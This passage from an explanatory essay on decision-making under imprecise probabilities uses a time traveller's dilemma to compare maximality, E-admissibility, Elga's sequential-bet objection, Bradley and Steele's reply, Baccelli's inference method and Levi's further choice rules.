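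Suppose the traveller could also make a shorter trip worth 45 − 190*p*. This trip is better than staying if *p* is below about 0.24, and better than the full trip if *p* is above about 0.26. Neither staying nor the full trip is better throughout the range, so maximality allows the shorter trip. But no value of *p* makes it the best of the three, so E-admissibility rules it out, even though such a compromise may feel prudent.

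Elga thinks ranges lead to irrational choices. In his example, your probability for a claim H runs from 10 to 80 per cent, and someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other. On the first, you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. On the second, you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. If you take both, you are certain to gain $5. Someone with an exact probability would always accept at least one, because the first is worth taking if the probability of H is below 60 per cent and the second if it is above 40. Permissive rules allow you to refuse both, and the cautious rule requires you to refuse each bet if you consider them separately.

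The traveller could face such a pair without a bookmaker. Suppose a small trip is worth 10 if Continuing is true and −15 if Ending is true. Recording all she remembers of the source timeline's music and science is worth 20 if Ending is true, because no other record will outlast that timeline, and −5 if Continuing is true, because she has wasted her time. Doing both is worth 5 on either hypothesis. With her range for *p*, she may refuse the trip because Ending might be true and then refuse to write because Ending might be false.

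The midpoint rule avoids this, but Elga thinks it defeats the purpose of having a range. Someone with a range of 10 to 80 per cent would have to value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, yet evidence too vague for an exact probability is surely too vague for an exact price. He concludes that a perfectly rational person has exact probabilities. He doesn't claim that the evidence always singles out one, so two travellers might reasonably settle on 0.2 and 0.4, as long as each keeps to one figure.

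Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The traveller can do so by choosing between whole plans. "Do both" beats "do neither" by 5 for every value of *p*, so even the permissive rule forbids the plan of doing neither. She risks doing neither only if she forgets the first decision when she makes the second.

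A traveller's choices can reveal more about her beliefs if she has a range of probabilities than if she has one exact prior. Economists have usually held that choices can reveal people's probabilities only if they can influence which state of the world comes about, and the traveller can't influence the laws of nature. Baccelli argues that the cautious rule offers another way to infer her probabilities. A cautious traveller uses 0.6 to judge anything that would be bad if Ending were true, and 0.05 to judge anything that would be good. Because she uses different probabilities for different options, explaining her choices with some other range would generally mean rescaling her values differently for each option. If we assume that her values don't shift in that way, her choices can in principle reveal both ends of the range. This method doesn't work for a traveller who has one exact prior and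 maximizes expected value. Baccelli also warns that the range we recover may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as belief.

The philosopher Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, added further steps for choosing among the options it allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the next step is to prefer those that best keep the allowed options open, and the last is to pick the one with the best worst outcome. Both steps favour staying. If the traveller stays, she can still leave next year, but if she leaves and Ending is true, nobody can undo it. Waiting doesn't disadvantage the factory workers, because she can set the machine for 2020 as easily from 2041 as from 2040. It also guarantees the source timeline another year, during which physicists may rule out some of the models. The same reasoning will apply in 2041, so she could keep postponing the trip for as long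 as she lives and the machine works.
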